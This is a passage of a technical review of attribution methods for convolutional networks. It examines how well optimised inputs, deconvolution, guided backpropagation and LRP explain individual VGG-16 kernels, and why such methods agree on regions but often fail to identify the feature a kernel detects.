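| Deconvolution | 0.58 ± 0.22 | 0.54 ± 0.18 | 0.45 ± 0.20 | 0.20 ± 0.17 | 0.11 ± 0.19 |
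| LRP | 0.43 ± 0.22 | 0.18 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.11 | 0.17 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.18 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.21 ± 0.29 | 0.14 ± 0.18 | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.19 ± 0.14 | 0.14 ± 0.18 |

The optimised inputs reproduce the feature maps far better than the attribution maps do in every block, and in most blocks the gap is several times the standard deviation. Among the attribution methods, only deconvolution declines block by block. LRP loses most of its score by block 2. Guided backpropagation scores just 0.21 even in block 1, where a response depends on a patch 5 pixels wide, so its failure to reproduce feature maps has little to do with higher layers.

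The second table gives the MSE for the other kernels, where lower is better.

| Method | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised input | 0.25 ± 0.20 | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.34 ± 0.52 | 0.07 ± 0.46 | 0.07 ± 0.46 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 ± 0.57 | 2.24 ± 1.33 | 4.25 ± 1.85 | 2.10 ± 1.51 | 0.39 ± 0.28 |
| LRP | 0.16 ± 0.16 | 0.56 ± 0.37 | 1.51 ± 0.96 | 1.02 ± 0.96 | 0.27 ± 0.32 |
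| Guided backpropagation | 0.67 ± 0.62 | 1.51 ± 0.61 | 2.88 ± 1.03 | 1.67 ± 1.23 | 0.39 ± 0.33 |

LRP suppresses the other kernels better than the optimised input does in block 1, and about equally well in block 2. From block 3 onwards, the optimised input suppresses them clearly better than LRP does.

Zhuang and colleagues infer from the low values in blocks 4 and 5 that kernels in higher layers respond to more distinct features, so that one can stay active while the rest are suppressed, and from the higher values in blocks 2 and 3 that kernels there are more closely related. The attribution baselines make this doubtful for block 5. Between blocks 3 and 5, the MSE of the optimised inputs falls by a factor of about 5, while that of the attribution maps falls by factors of 6 to 11, although the attribution methods don't try to suppress anything. Much of the fall is probably due to the layer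 itself, for instance to weaker or sparser responses. The evidence is stronger for block 4, where the MSE of the optimised inputs is about a fifth of its block 3 value, while the baselines fall by only a third to a half. Dividing each MSE by the value for the original photograph would have made the blocks comparable.

The MSE has a mean of 0.07 but a spread of 0.46, and since an MSE can't be negative, a few images must have had very large errors. For example, these figures would result if about 2% of images had an MSE of around 3 and the rest had zero. The study reports the same mean and spread for blocks 4 and 5, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

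A scatter plot for block 4 uses MSE instead of SSIM, showing the error on the chosen kernel against the error on the others for each test image. The optimised inputs cluster near zero on both axes, while the attribution maps are much more spread out. The optimised inputs' advantage is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of SSIM, though MSE is also sensitive to the brightness of the attribution maps.

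### What each loss contributes

Zhuang and colleagues repeated the search without the suppression loss and then without the regularisation loss:

| Losses in use | SSIM, chosen kernel | MSE, other kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation and regularisation | 0.89 ± 0.11 | 2.66 ± 3.22 |
| Preservation and suppression | 0.82 ± 0.17 | 0.34 ± 0.74 |
| All three | 0.84 ± 0.15 | 0.25 ± 0.03 |

Leaving out the suppression loss raises the SSIM slightly but makes the MSE more than ten times as high. The suppression loss therefore works as intended, though it makes the reproduction slightly worse. Regularisation affects these scores much less, because removing it changes the SSIM by 0.02, well within the standard deviation.

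The study doesn't specify which layers this comparison covers. The full method's averages nearly match those over all five blocks in the main experiment (0.84 and 0.26), so the comparison may pool all five blocks. If so, the standard deviation of 0.03 can't be right, because the block averages alone range from 0.07 to 0.55.

The SSIM of 0.89 without suppression is far above any attribution method's score, but the search that produced it did not remove features that drive other kernels. An explanation image can therefore reproduce a kernel's feature map very well without being specific to that kernel.

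### Higher layers, and kernels that respond to colour

The claim that the methods agree on the region at higher layers is based on example images. For kernels at several depths, Zhuang and colleagues showed the optimised inputs beside the attribution maps, along with the feature map each image produced. Only the optimised inputs reproduced the original map, so the researchers concluded that the attribution methods find the right region but recover only part of the information that activates the kernel.

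They never measured the overlap between maps. The simplest way would be to mark the strongest part of each map, then divide the area two maps share by the total area they cover together. They would also need to compare the result with chance, because large regions overlap whatever they show. If two maps each cover 70% of an image, this ratio is at least 0.4 even if the maps are unrelated. The observation is plausible, and there are reasons to expect it in higher layers, but a few hand-picked examples can't show how strong or how common the overlap is.

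The study also names a feature for some kernels. One kernel in the first convolutional layer responded to several regions of a picture containing almost every colour, and the optimised input kept only green. The study tested another kernel, whose layer it does not give, on three photographs. The optimised inputs and deconvolution consistently showed orange, LRP showed a changing mixture of colours, and guided backpropagation showed purple.

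To check this, they gave the network a synthetic picture containing all the colours and looked directly at the kernel's feature map, which showed that the kernel responded to colours from red through orange to yellow. This is the best test of specificity in the study, since it doesn't rely on any of the four methods. The result supports orange over purple but shows that "orange" is too narrow a description. Deconvolution also passed the test, although its images reproduce feature maps much less accurately on average. The purple result needs some caution too, because a guided backpropagation map holds a score for each colour channel, and the colour that appears when the three scores are displayed as red, green and blue need not match a colour in the photograph.

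In the most striking example, two kernels had almost the same feature map on one photograph. Their optimised inputs showed different colours, while each attribution method gave nearly the same picture for both. Each kernel kept its own colour when inputs were optimised for other photographs and for the synthetic colour picture. Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the kernels respond to different colours and that only their method reveals this.

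They may be right, but the method is built to produce a difference. When it explains the first kernel, the suppression loss penalises the second kernel's response, and vice versa. Suppose both kernels responded mainly to orange in the photograph, but one would also respond to red and the other to yellow. The search could replace the orange with red for the first kernel and with yellow for the second. The two images would correctly show how the kernels differ, but neither would show what they mainly responded to in that photograph. Repeating the search on other photographs would give the same colours. A more direct test would be to change the colour of the region and see which kernel stops responding, as in the lawn example.

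### Several images for one feature map

Optimising an image to reproduce one kernel's feature map doesn't give a unique result. Zhuang and colleagues varied the weight of the regularisation loss and obtained several optimised inputs for the same kernel and photograph. These inputs all gave almost the same feature map as the photograph and contained similar information, but they clearly looked different. The examples cover four kernels at different layers. For two of these, they also show versions with increased contrast, because the unenhanced images were hard to see.

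Zhuang and colleagues see this as partly beneficial, since a kernel that tolerates some variation can recognise the same object in different photographs. But they acknowledge that it makes the kernel harder to interpret, and leave open whether all or only some of the visible information in an optimised input causes the response. If two optimised images contain the same orange patch but only one has a faint texture, the texture can't be necessary. A single image would not show this, so a reader needs to compare several before naming a feature.

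### Is it fair to feed attribution maps back?

The comparison strongly favours the new method, so its better scores are unsurprising. Its preservation loss compares the same two feature maps that SSIM later compares, and its suppression loss adds up the same responses that the MSE squares. The method can adjust the image for up to 10,000 steps to reduce both losses. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP each make one backward pass, without running the result back through the network.

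The test is still worth running, because if an image is supposed to contain the features that caused a response, giving it to the network is a reasonable way to check. Deconvolution's output was also originally called a reconstruction. The results show that none of the three kinds of attribution map can replace the photograph as the network's input, at least with the scaling used here. They don't show that the maps gave high scores to the wrong pixels, since a correct map of scores need not work as an image.

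A fairer comparison could multiply every attribution map by whatever single factor gives the best SSIM, which would remove the brightness problem. Alternatively, it could use the map as a mask, keeping the photograph's pixels where the scores are high and blurring the rest, so that the network receives real colours. It could also include other methods that optimise an image or a mask. Zhuang and colleagues cite several but compare their method with none of them.

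The study seems to have remained a preprint. As of April 2025, first author Jia-Xin Zhuang's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists no journal or conference version, though it lists Zhuang's later conference papers on other subjects. dblp doesn't track replications, so it can't show whether anyone has repeated the experiment. Anyone who tries will have to choose the loss weights, the scaling of the attribution maps, the LRP rule and the SSIM window themselves, and at least the first two could change the scores considerably.

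## Why do different methods highlight the same regions at higher layers?

The simplest reason is that every method uses the kernel's feature map, which already shows roughly where the kernel responded. Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP all begin from the active positions in that map and send nothing back from positions that are zero. The optimised input has the same map as its target. Zhuang and colleagues saw all four methods highlight largely the same regions on VGG-16, but these aren't four independent findings because all four images derive from the same map. The overlap does show that no method lost the location on the way back to the pixels.

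### What the receptive field allows

A method that follows the network's connections can't highlight a pixel outside the receptive fields of the positions it started from. No path leads from such a pixel to the response, so its gradient is zero, and the signals of deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP never reach it. Occlusion also excludes these pixels, because covering them doesn't change the response.

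This limits the methods more at some layers than at others. The table shows the area that can affect one position near the middle of the map, calculated by squaring the receptive field widths given earlier.

| Last layer of block | Receptive field, pixels | Share of image area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 14 × 14 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 40 × 40 | 3% |
| 4 | 92 × 92 | 17% |
| 5 | 196 × 196 | 77% |

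In block 5, only the four central positions have their whole receptive field inside the image. A corner position uses less than a quarter of the image because the rest of its receptive field falls on the zero padding.

The limit is therefore tightest in the lowest layers. Any two methods must highlight the same area to within a few pixels for one position in block 1, but for one in block 5 they could highlight quite different parts of the photograph and still stay within the receptive field. If the kernel responds at a dozen scattered positions, the combined fields can cover nearly the whole photograph. The receptive field alone can't explain why maps overlap in higher layers.

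### Most of the influence comes from the centre

Pixels in a receptive field don't all matter equally. Luo and colleagues define the effective receptive field as the pixels that have a non-negligible effect on a response, and they measure the effect with the gradient. Central pixels have more effect because more paths lead from them to the response. Take a single row of pixels and three convolutions, each 3 wide with every weight equal to 1. The response depends on seven pixels:

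```
pixel                   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
paths to the response   1   3   6   7   6   3   1
```

With these weights, each pixel's gradient equals its number of paths. The middle three pixels have 19 of the 27 paths. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central 3 × 3 block has about half of the total influence although it makes up 18% of the field.

With more layers, this profile approaches a bell curve. For n layers of the same kind, the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, but the width of the bell curve grows only in proportion to √n. The effective part's share of the whole therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Luo and colleagues derived this for simplified networks and then checked it on networks with random weights. The fitted exponents were 0.56 for the width and −0.43 for the share, fairly close to the predicted 0.5 and −0.5.

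The same reasoning gives a rough figure for VGG-16 if we assume that all weights are equal and that each max-pooling step picks a position in its window at random. Adding up the spread from each layer, scaled by that layer's spacing, gives a standard deviation of about 26 pixels at the last convolution. About 95% of the influence in each direction would then fall within a band 106 pixels wide, a little over half the width of the 196-pixel field. A square of that width covers 22% of the image, compared with 77% for the full field. The trained network will differ from this estimate because its weights are unequal and because Luo and colleagues found that the effective receptive field grows during training.

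Deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP send signals along the same paths as the gradient, however they handle each ReLU, so they share its bias towards the centre. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation also reuse the same forward-pass information about pooling, which makes their results even more similar. Two methods can therefore highlight the same area, about 100 pixels across, but give different indications of what the kernel detects there.

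### How much overlap would chance produce?

The overlap measure suggested earlier is called intersection over union (IoU). It is the area that two marked regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Identical regions score 1, and regions that don't overlap score 0.

The score that chance alone would give depends on how large the regions are. If two independent random masks each cover a share p of the image, they are expected to share p² of it, and together they cover 2p − p². Their IoU is therefore about

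p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

You can correct for this by subtracting the chance level from the observed IoU and dividing by the largest possible improvement, 1 minus the chance level. The last column shows the result for an observed IoU of 0.5.

| Share of image each mask covers | IoU by chance | Corrected score for an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.13 |
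| 77% | 0.63 | −0.34 |

Attribution maps for higher layers tend to highlight broader regions, so some of the extra overlap there would occur by chance. An IoU of 0.5 is good evidence of agreement between small regions, but it would be worse than chance between two regions that each fill a whole block 5 receptive field. Marking the same share of every map, say the top 10% of pixels, would remove the effect of region size.

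Random masks are too lenient a baseline, because attribution maps form connected patches and photographers tend to put the main object near the middle. A stricter baseline would compare maps for different kernels. If one kernel's deconvolution map overlaps another kernel's guided backpropagation map as much as it overlaps the same kernel's, the agreement comes from the photograph or the layer rather than the kernel.

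### Comparing methods at the same depth

The best measurements of how localisation changes with depth are for category scores rather than kernels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) tested methods on images for which they knew roughly where the evidence should lie. They extended the tests to seven networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

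Their grid test, which they took from earlier work, joins four photographs of different categories into a 2 × 2 grid. The network had classified each photograph with at least 99% confidence on its own. A method then explains the score for one of the four categories, and its localisation score is

positive attribution inside the correct photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform one scores 0.25. The test isn't fully reliable, because a second dog in the grid can raise the network's score for the first dog's breed.

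The disconnection test removes this problem. Rao and colleagues ran each of the four photographs through the convolutional layers separately, then gave each its own classifier, so that the other three could not affect its score. Any attribution to those three is certainly wrong. They also put photographs of the same category in two opposite corners, to catch methods that highlight everything resembling that category.

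Researchers usually apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer and gradient methods to the pixels, which gives Grad-CAM a much easier task. To make the comparison fair, Rao and colleagues assigned the scores at the same layer for every method. They split the network in two at that layer, treated the first part as preprocessing, and explained only the second part. On the grid test, the results were as follows:

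| Method | Scores assigned to pixels | Scores assigned to the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel × gradient, integrated gradients | Little better than chance | About as good as Grad-CAM |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation | Little better than chance | Noisy, only slightly concentrated |
| Grad-CAM | Typically below chance | Good |
| Occlusion | Good for about half the images | Considerably better |
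| LRP, positive-only in most layers | Good | Good |

At the last layer, the results of integrated gradients, a path method, were hard to distinguish from those of Grad-CAM, although the two methods work quite differently. But the plain gradient and guided backpropagation were still noisy at that layer.

LRP's good scores on pixels depended on the rule used. When Rao and colleagues gave positive contributions little or no extra weight, LRP localised poorly on pixels. They think the positive-only rule does well because it preserves the signs assigned near the output down to the pixels. The map then depends heavily on where the evidence appears in the last layers, and it leaves out negative contributions from the layers between those and the pixels.

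Rao and colleagues also checked whether different methods succeed and fail on the same images, by correlating their localisation scores on VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16. At the last layer, the scores of every pair of methods were moderately to strongly correlated. At the pixels, activation-based methods such as Grad-CAM correlated poorly with the others. Correlated scores don't prove that the maps overlap, because two maps could both put 80% of their attribution on the correct photograph but on different parts of it.

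Rao and colleagues always started from the category score and varied the layer at which they assigned attribution scores, whereas Zhuang and colleagues varied the layer of the kernel they started from and always assigned the scores to pixels. A map for a kernel in block 5 has to pass back through all thirteen convolutional layers, so it resembles the difficult left-hand column of the table more than the easy right-hand one. The agreement at the last layer therefore doesn't confirm the overlap on VGG-16, but it does support the narrower point that methods agree more when fewer layers separate the target from the scores.

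### Blurring brings the maps together

Pixel maps that look noisy can still contain a good estimate of the location. Rao and colleagues blurred pixel-level integrated gradients maps for ResNet-18 and correlated their localisation scores with those of Grad-CAM at the last layer, using grid images 448 pixels wide.

| Width of blur window, pixels | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 0.34 | 0.18 |
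| 17 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 65 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 129 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 257 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Blurring averages out the fine detail, where positive and negative scores alternate, and leaves a broad region much like Grad-CAM's. It adds no information about the network. With a wide enough blur, the pixel maps on VGG-11 localised better than Grad-CAM. Rao and colleagues suggest that a small effective receptive field may explain this, because summing pixel × gradient over the area that drives a response gives the response itself, apart from the biases.

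This is the clearest evidence that methods can agree on a region while disagreeing about the details inside it, but it doesn't apply to every method and network. Blurring pixel × gradient maps raised the correlation from 0.27 to at most 0.49 on VGG-11 and hardly changed it on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues trace the difference to batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that recentres the responses and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they added this step to VGG-11, blurring stopped helping there too.

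### Why Grad-CAM does badly in shallow layers

Grad-CAM localises categories poorly except near the last convolutional layer, and Rao and colleagues found this in all seven networks they tested. Because Grad-CAM weights whole feature maps, it can only highlight places where the kernels respond. Shallow kernels respond to edges and colours all over the image, and a single weight per map cannot keep the edges of a dog while discarding those of a fence behind it. On the grid test, Grad-CAM maps computed at the input pixels highlighted edges in all four photographs of the grid.

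The single weight causes errors at the last layer as well. In the disconnection test, Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated category, although only one could affect the score. A category's kernels respond to both photographs, and averaging the gradient over the map removes the information about which response affected the score. Pixel × gradient and integrated gradients avoided this error because the gradient is zero everywhere in a disconnected photograph.

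Researchers disagree about why maps from deeper layers fit objects better. A deep layer's coarse grid makes its map smooth, which might be enough to make the map look better. Cui and Fan (2026) argue against this explanation in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They used DETR, an object detector whose encoder processes the output of a convolutional network without changing its resolution. Maps based on the encoder's features matched the objects better than maps based on the convolutional features. Cui and Fan conclude that layers differ in how far they have extracted features from the image, and that a map from any layer is a valid explanation of the output.

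Their evidence shows that resolution can't be the only reason, but it comes from a few example images of one detector. The encoder also combines information from distant positions, which convolutions do only gradually, so the layers being compared differ in more than depth. Blurring alone greatly improved maps at the pixel level, which suggests that smoothness matters too.

Cui and Fan measure a map's attribution error, which is the gap between the sum of its scores and the difference in the network's output between a black image and the photograph. With their method, this error was small for all five stages of a VGG network. But, as with the LRP rules, the same total can be distributed across the image in different ways.

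### Conspicuous things attract every method

The photograph itself can also make methods agree. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 photographs of each. For some networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the category. For others, they put it on half of each, so it didn't help. A third group trained without watermarks. The researchers then applied five methods, including deconvolution and two versions of LRP, to a test set of photographs with and without the watermark.

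In all three groups, and with all five methods, the watermarked area received about twice the image's average importance. If attribution maps mainly reflected what a network had learned to use, the watermark should have stood out most in the first group, whose networks clearly relied on it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the category. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful or a useless clue in training explained only 2% to 3%.

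A simple edge filter, which uses no neural network, showed a similar increase on watermarked photographs. Clark and colleagues also repeated the test with inverted colour values, so dark pixels had high values. Deconvolution and one version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests they respond to edges. The other version of LRP now gave it less, which suggests it responds to the size of the pixel values. The methods had agreed on photographs with the original colours partly because the watermark was both bright and sharp-edged.

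These results may not fully apply to kernels, because Clark and colleagues explained the category output of a single convolutional architecture, with each method at its default settings. A feature can also affect a network without helping it with the task. The networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 on photographs where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs, so the watermark influenced their output, and some of the attribution to it may have been correct. This distinction matters even more for kernels, because a kernel that detects edges responds to the watermark's edges whether or not they help with the task.

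Salience is likely to matter most where the other constraints are weak. The receptive field limits the methods to a very small area in block 1, but by block 5 it covers most of the photograph, and several methods can highlight the same bright, sharp-edged object within it.

### When the methods disagree

Studies of category predictions often find that methods disagree, the opposite of what Zhuang and colleagues saw. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work, and 21 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them said that the raw scores of different methods aren't comparable, so they checked whether the methods chose the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

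Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the k highest-scoring features from each explanation and calculates

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k sets / k

By these measures, six methods often disagreed when tested on four datasets and eight models, and this held across types of model and data. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

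Feature agreement on pixels can be low even when two maps highlight the same object. Suppose the ball on the lawn covers 10% of the photograph, or about 5,000 pixels, and two methods each place their top 500 pixels at random on the ball. On average they share 50 pixels, so the feature agreement is 0.1 and the IoU is about 0.05. A person looking at the two maps would see speckles on the same ball and say the methods agree. Blurring both maps before marking the regions would raise the IoU to nearly 1.

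| Study | What the methods explained | What received scores | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | One kernel's feature map | Pixels | Regions, by eye | Largely the same in higher layers |
| Rao and colleagues | Category score | Cells of the last convolutional layer | Share of attribution in the correct photograph | Similar for several methods |
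| Rao and colleagues | Category score | Pixels | Share of attribution in the correct photograph | Large differences |
| Krishna and colleagues | Model's prediction | Input features | Top features, order and signs | Frequent disagreement |

The results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of agreement. Methods agree most when they start from the same few positions and the comparison is coarse. They agree less when the comparison depends on individual pixels, their order or their signs, or when the signal has to pass through many layers. Methods also have more room to disagree when they explain a category score than when they explain a single kernel. In VGG-16, a category score depends on all 512 kernels of the last convolutional layer at all 196 positions, so methods can differ in which of those responses they treat as important. For a single kernel, the feature map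 already determines which responses matter.

Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that an explanation is right. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models partly to make explanation methods agree, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. Such a model's explanations could match because its training rewarded the match, so a user would still need another way to check whether they were correct.

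## Why does a shared region not identify the feature a kernel responds to?

When several methods highlight the same region for a kernel, you can conclude that what is visible there explains the kernel only if the methods would have highlighted something else for a different kernel. If a method gives the same map for the orange, stripe and outline kernels in the lawn example, its agreement with other methods confirms where the ball is but not which of the ball's features each kernel detects. You can check whether a method's map depends on the kernel by keeping the photograph fixed and changing the kernel.

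### Swapping the kernel

*Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) treats a backward pass as a function of the forward-pass information and the starting neuron, meaning one position in one kernel's feature map. Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept its forward-pass information, and changed only the starting neuron. At the centre of the last pooling layer, they started from the most active neuron, then from another neuron picked at random, and finally from a random positive mixture of neurons. Neurons at the same position belong to different kernels, so replacing one with another changes the kernel but not the location.

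The pictures barely changed, whether Mahendran and Vedaldi used the gradient, deconvolution or a hybrid with guided backpropagation's ReLU rule. The pictures changed least when the backward pass started from the category outputs, deeper in the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the picture depends mainly on information from the forward pass, and that these methods characterise individual neurons poorly, especially deep ones. They judged the similarity by eye, so the experiment doesn't show how large the remaining differences were.

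This problem is easy to miss because researchers often choose photographs that strongly activate the kernel they want to explain. If a kernel responds most to dog faces, the photograph will contain a dog face, and a map highlighting the face will look right even if the method would have highlighted the face for any kernel.

The forward-pass information also contains much of the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's output plus parts of this information. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the pooling switches than with the record of which units were on, and even lower with both.

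In a control experiment, the highlighted area for the last pooling layer of VGG-16 stayed about the same size when the backward pass used random convolution weights and no information from the forward pass. The size therefore comes from the architecture. Increasing the contrast showed that the map continued faintly across the whole receptive field.

Even so, some of the maps do locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi started from the strongest category output and gave the resulting maps to GrabCut, a program that turns a rough indication of an object into an outline. They compared the outlines with correct ones for 4,276 ImageNet photographs, using intersection over union:

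| Map given to GrabCut | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Hybrid with guided backpropagation's rule | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A fixed blob that ignored the photograph scored 0.46, so deconvolution added almost nothing, while the other two methods clearly located the object. The networks had not been trained to classify more than half of the 445 object categories. The maps seem to highlight whatever foreground object the network has detected, and choosing a different category neuron does not make them highlight a different object.

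According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, activation maximisation, which searches for an image that excites a neuron, avoids the problem because it starts from noise and updates the forward-pass information at every step. Zhuang and colleagues also update this information at every step when they optimise their inputs, but their search seems to have started from the photograph rather than from noise.

### How the starting signal fades

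Sixt and colleagues found a mathematical reason why some methods produce maps that barely depend on the scores they start from. In positive-only LRP, each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix. The matrix's entries are the shares of each unit's relevance that its inputs receive, so none of them is negative. Over many layers, the product of these matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. A rank-1 matrix turns any starting scores into a multiple of that vector, and rescaling the map for display removes the multiplier.

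A two-by-two example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.3 to the second, while the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. We start once from kernel A and once from kernel B:

```
Z  =  | 0.7  0.4 |
      | 0.3  0.6 |

                  from kernel A      from kernel B      gap
start             (1, 0)             (0, 1)             1
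after 1 layer     (0.70, 0.30)       (0.40, 0.60)       0.30
after 2 layers    (0.61, 0.39)       (0.52, 0.48)       0.09
after 3 layers    (0.583, 0.417)     (0.556, 0.444)     0.027
after 4 layers    (0.575, 0.425)     (0.567, 0.433)     0.008
```

The gap shrinks to 0.3 of its size at every layer, so after twelve layers it is less than a millionth of what it was at the start. Both kernels then give practically the same map.

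Negative entries can prevent this convergence. If the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), kernel A's signal is (1, 1), (0, 2) and (−2, 2) at successive layers, while kernel B's is (−1, 1), (−2, 0) and (−2, −2). The two signals stay at right angles however many layers they cross. The gradient's matrices contain negative weights, so neither the gradient nor basic LRP, which is equivalent to pixel times gradient, converges in this way.

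The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. It covers positive-only LRP and two methods that use the same rule, deep Taylor decomposition and excitation backpropagation. It doesn't cover deconvolution or guided backpropagation because they apply a ReLU to the signal itself, so a fixed matrix can't describe them.

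To measure convergence, Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals backwards from the final layer in place of the original one and calculated the cosine similarity between them at each layer. A value of 1 means the signals point in the same direction. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified backward rules reached at least 0.99, including deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP with double weight on positives. LRP with five times the weight on positives converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier.

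DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the responses to a photograph and to a reference image, was the exception among the modified rules. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too.

These measurements started at the network's output, so the signals also crossed fully connected layers, where every unit connects to every unit below. A signal from a deep kernel crosses only convolutions and pooling steps, and convergence through convolutions is slower and partly local. The closest comparison is a version of LRP that uses the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and a positive-weighted rule in the convolutions. Changing the top layers mainly made whole areas of these maps brighter or darker, while the detail inside those areas stayed the same. For a deep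 kernel, this suggests that the starting position determines which area lights up, and that the choice of kernel has much less effect on the detail within it.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Guided backpropagation also loses the starting signal, for a different reason. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a small network with random weights and enough kernels, the guided backpropagation map approximates the input photograph, whichever output you start from.

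An image patch and a kernel's weights can be treated as two vectors, and the kernel is active only if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. Guided backpropagation adds up the weights of the active kernels, all with positive signs because it discards negative signals. If the kernels' vectors are spread evenly in every direction, their components perpendicular to the patch cancel, and the sum points in the same direction as the patch. The plain gradient adds the same vectors with both positive and negative signs, so in a random network it produces noise.

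Deconvolution also produces noise in this small network, because it ignores which units were on. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, deconvolution's picture became recognisable, because a pooling switch usually selects a unit that was on and so supplies much of the missing information. In an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, both methods still reproduced fine details of a photograph of a cat.

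Training changes the result because learned kernels aren't spread evenly across all directions. Patches without edges, for example, may activate few early kernels and so disappear from the map. Nie and colleagues describe the trained case as partial image recovery. When they loaded trained weights into more of VGG-16's convolutional layers, the maps lost more background. Once the trained weights reached the fifth block, using trained or random weights in the later layers made almost no difference. A guided backpropagation map therefore contains information about the trained network, but mostly about its lower layers.

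Their explanation of the trained case is weaker than the theorem. They plotted the weights of two randomly chosen neurons in the first fully connected layer and found that the distributions looked alike. From this they inferred that signals from the two neurons would give nearly the same map. But two neurons can have the same distribution of weights and still apply those weights to different inputs. The argument also concerns fully connected neurons, not convolutional kernels.

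The experiments support the conclusion for categories more directly. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, maps for two random categories differed much more with the gradient than with guided backpropagation or deconvolution. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly did. This qualifies Mahendran and Vedaldi's result for the gradient, since its maps may look alike to a person and still differ a great deal pixel by pixel.

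Other researchers have measured the same weakness. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi and colleagues (2020) correlated VGG-16 maps for the categories with the highest and lowest scores. The correlation was close to 1 for guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation at every layer they tested. In *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), guided backpropagation was the least sensitive to the category and produced almost identical maps for "cat" and "bed" on one photograph.

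### Randomising the network's weights

You can also change the network that the backward pass goes through, rather than where the pass starts. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing trained weights with random ones, either in one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output downwards, and comparing the maps before and after. A map that stays the same cannot depend much on the learned values of those weights.

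Guided backpropagation did badly on this test. Sixt and colleagues repeated the cumulative version on VGG-16 and found that most of the other modified rules also did badly, producing nearly identical maps even after some convolutional layers were randomized. They also found that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' implementation of guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical when early layers changed.

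Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods, partly because a method that drew random dots would get an excellent score. The test rewards a low SSIM between the two maps, and SSIM is close to zero when the maps are unrelated. Gradient maps are noisy, which may account for some of their success on the test.

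They also argue that randomising the upper layers should leave part of an explanation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output. Strong responses also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit with random weights receives the same number of strong and weak responses, and every strong response is at least ten times as large as every weak one. When the strong responses' total contribution is positive, the weak responses' total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. If there are a hundred times as many weak responses as strong ones, this limit rises to 25%.

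Binder and colleagues then compared the methods on a different test. They blurred the 30 patches of each photograph that a method scored highest and measured how far the category's score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP had done worse under randomisation than the gradient, pixel times gradient and integrated gradients, but across 1,000 ImageNet photographs they were better at finding influential patches. Binder and colleagues conclude that randomisation can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

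This is a good defence of the methods as explanations of a category, where the aim is to find influential pixels, but it doesn't help with specificity. If strong responses in the lower layers dominate the map regardless of the weights above them, the map cannot show which higher kernel used those responses.

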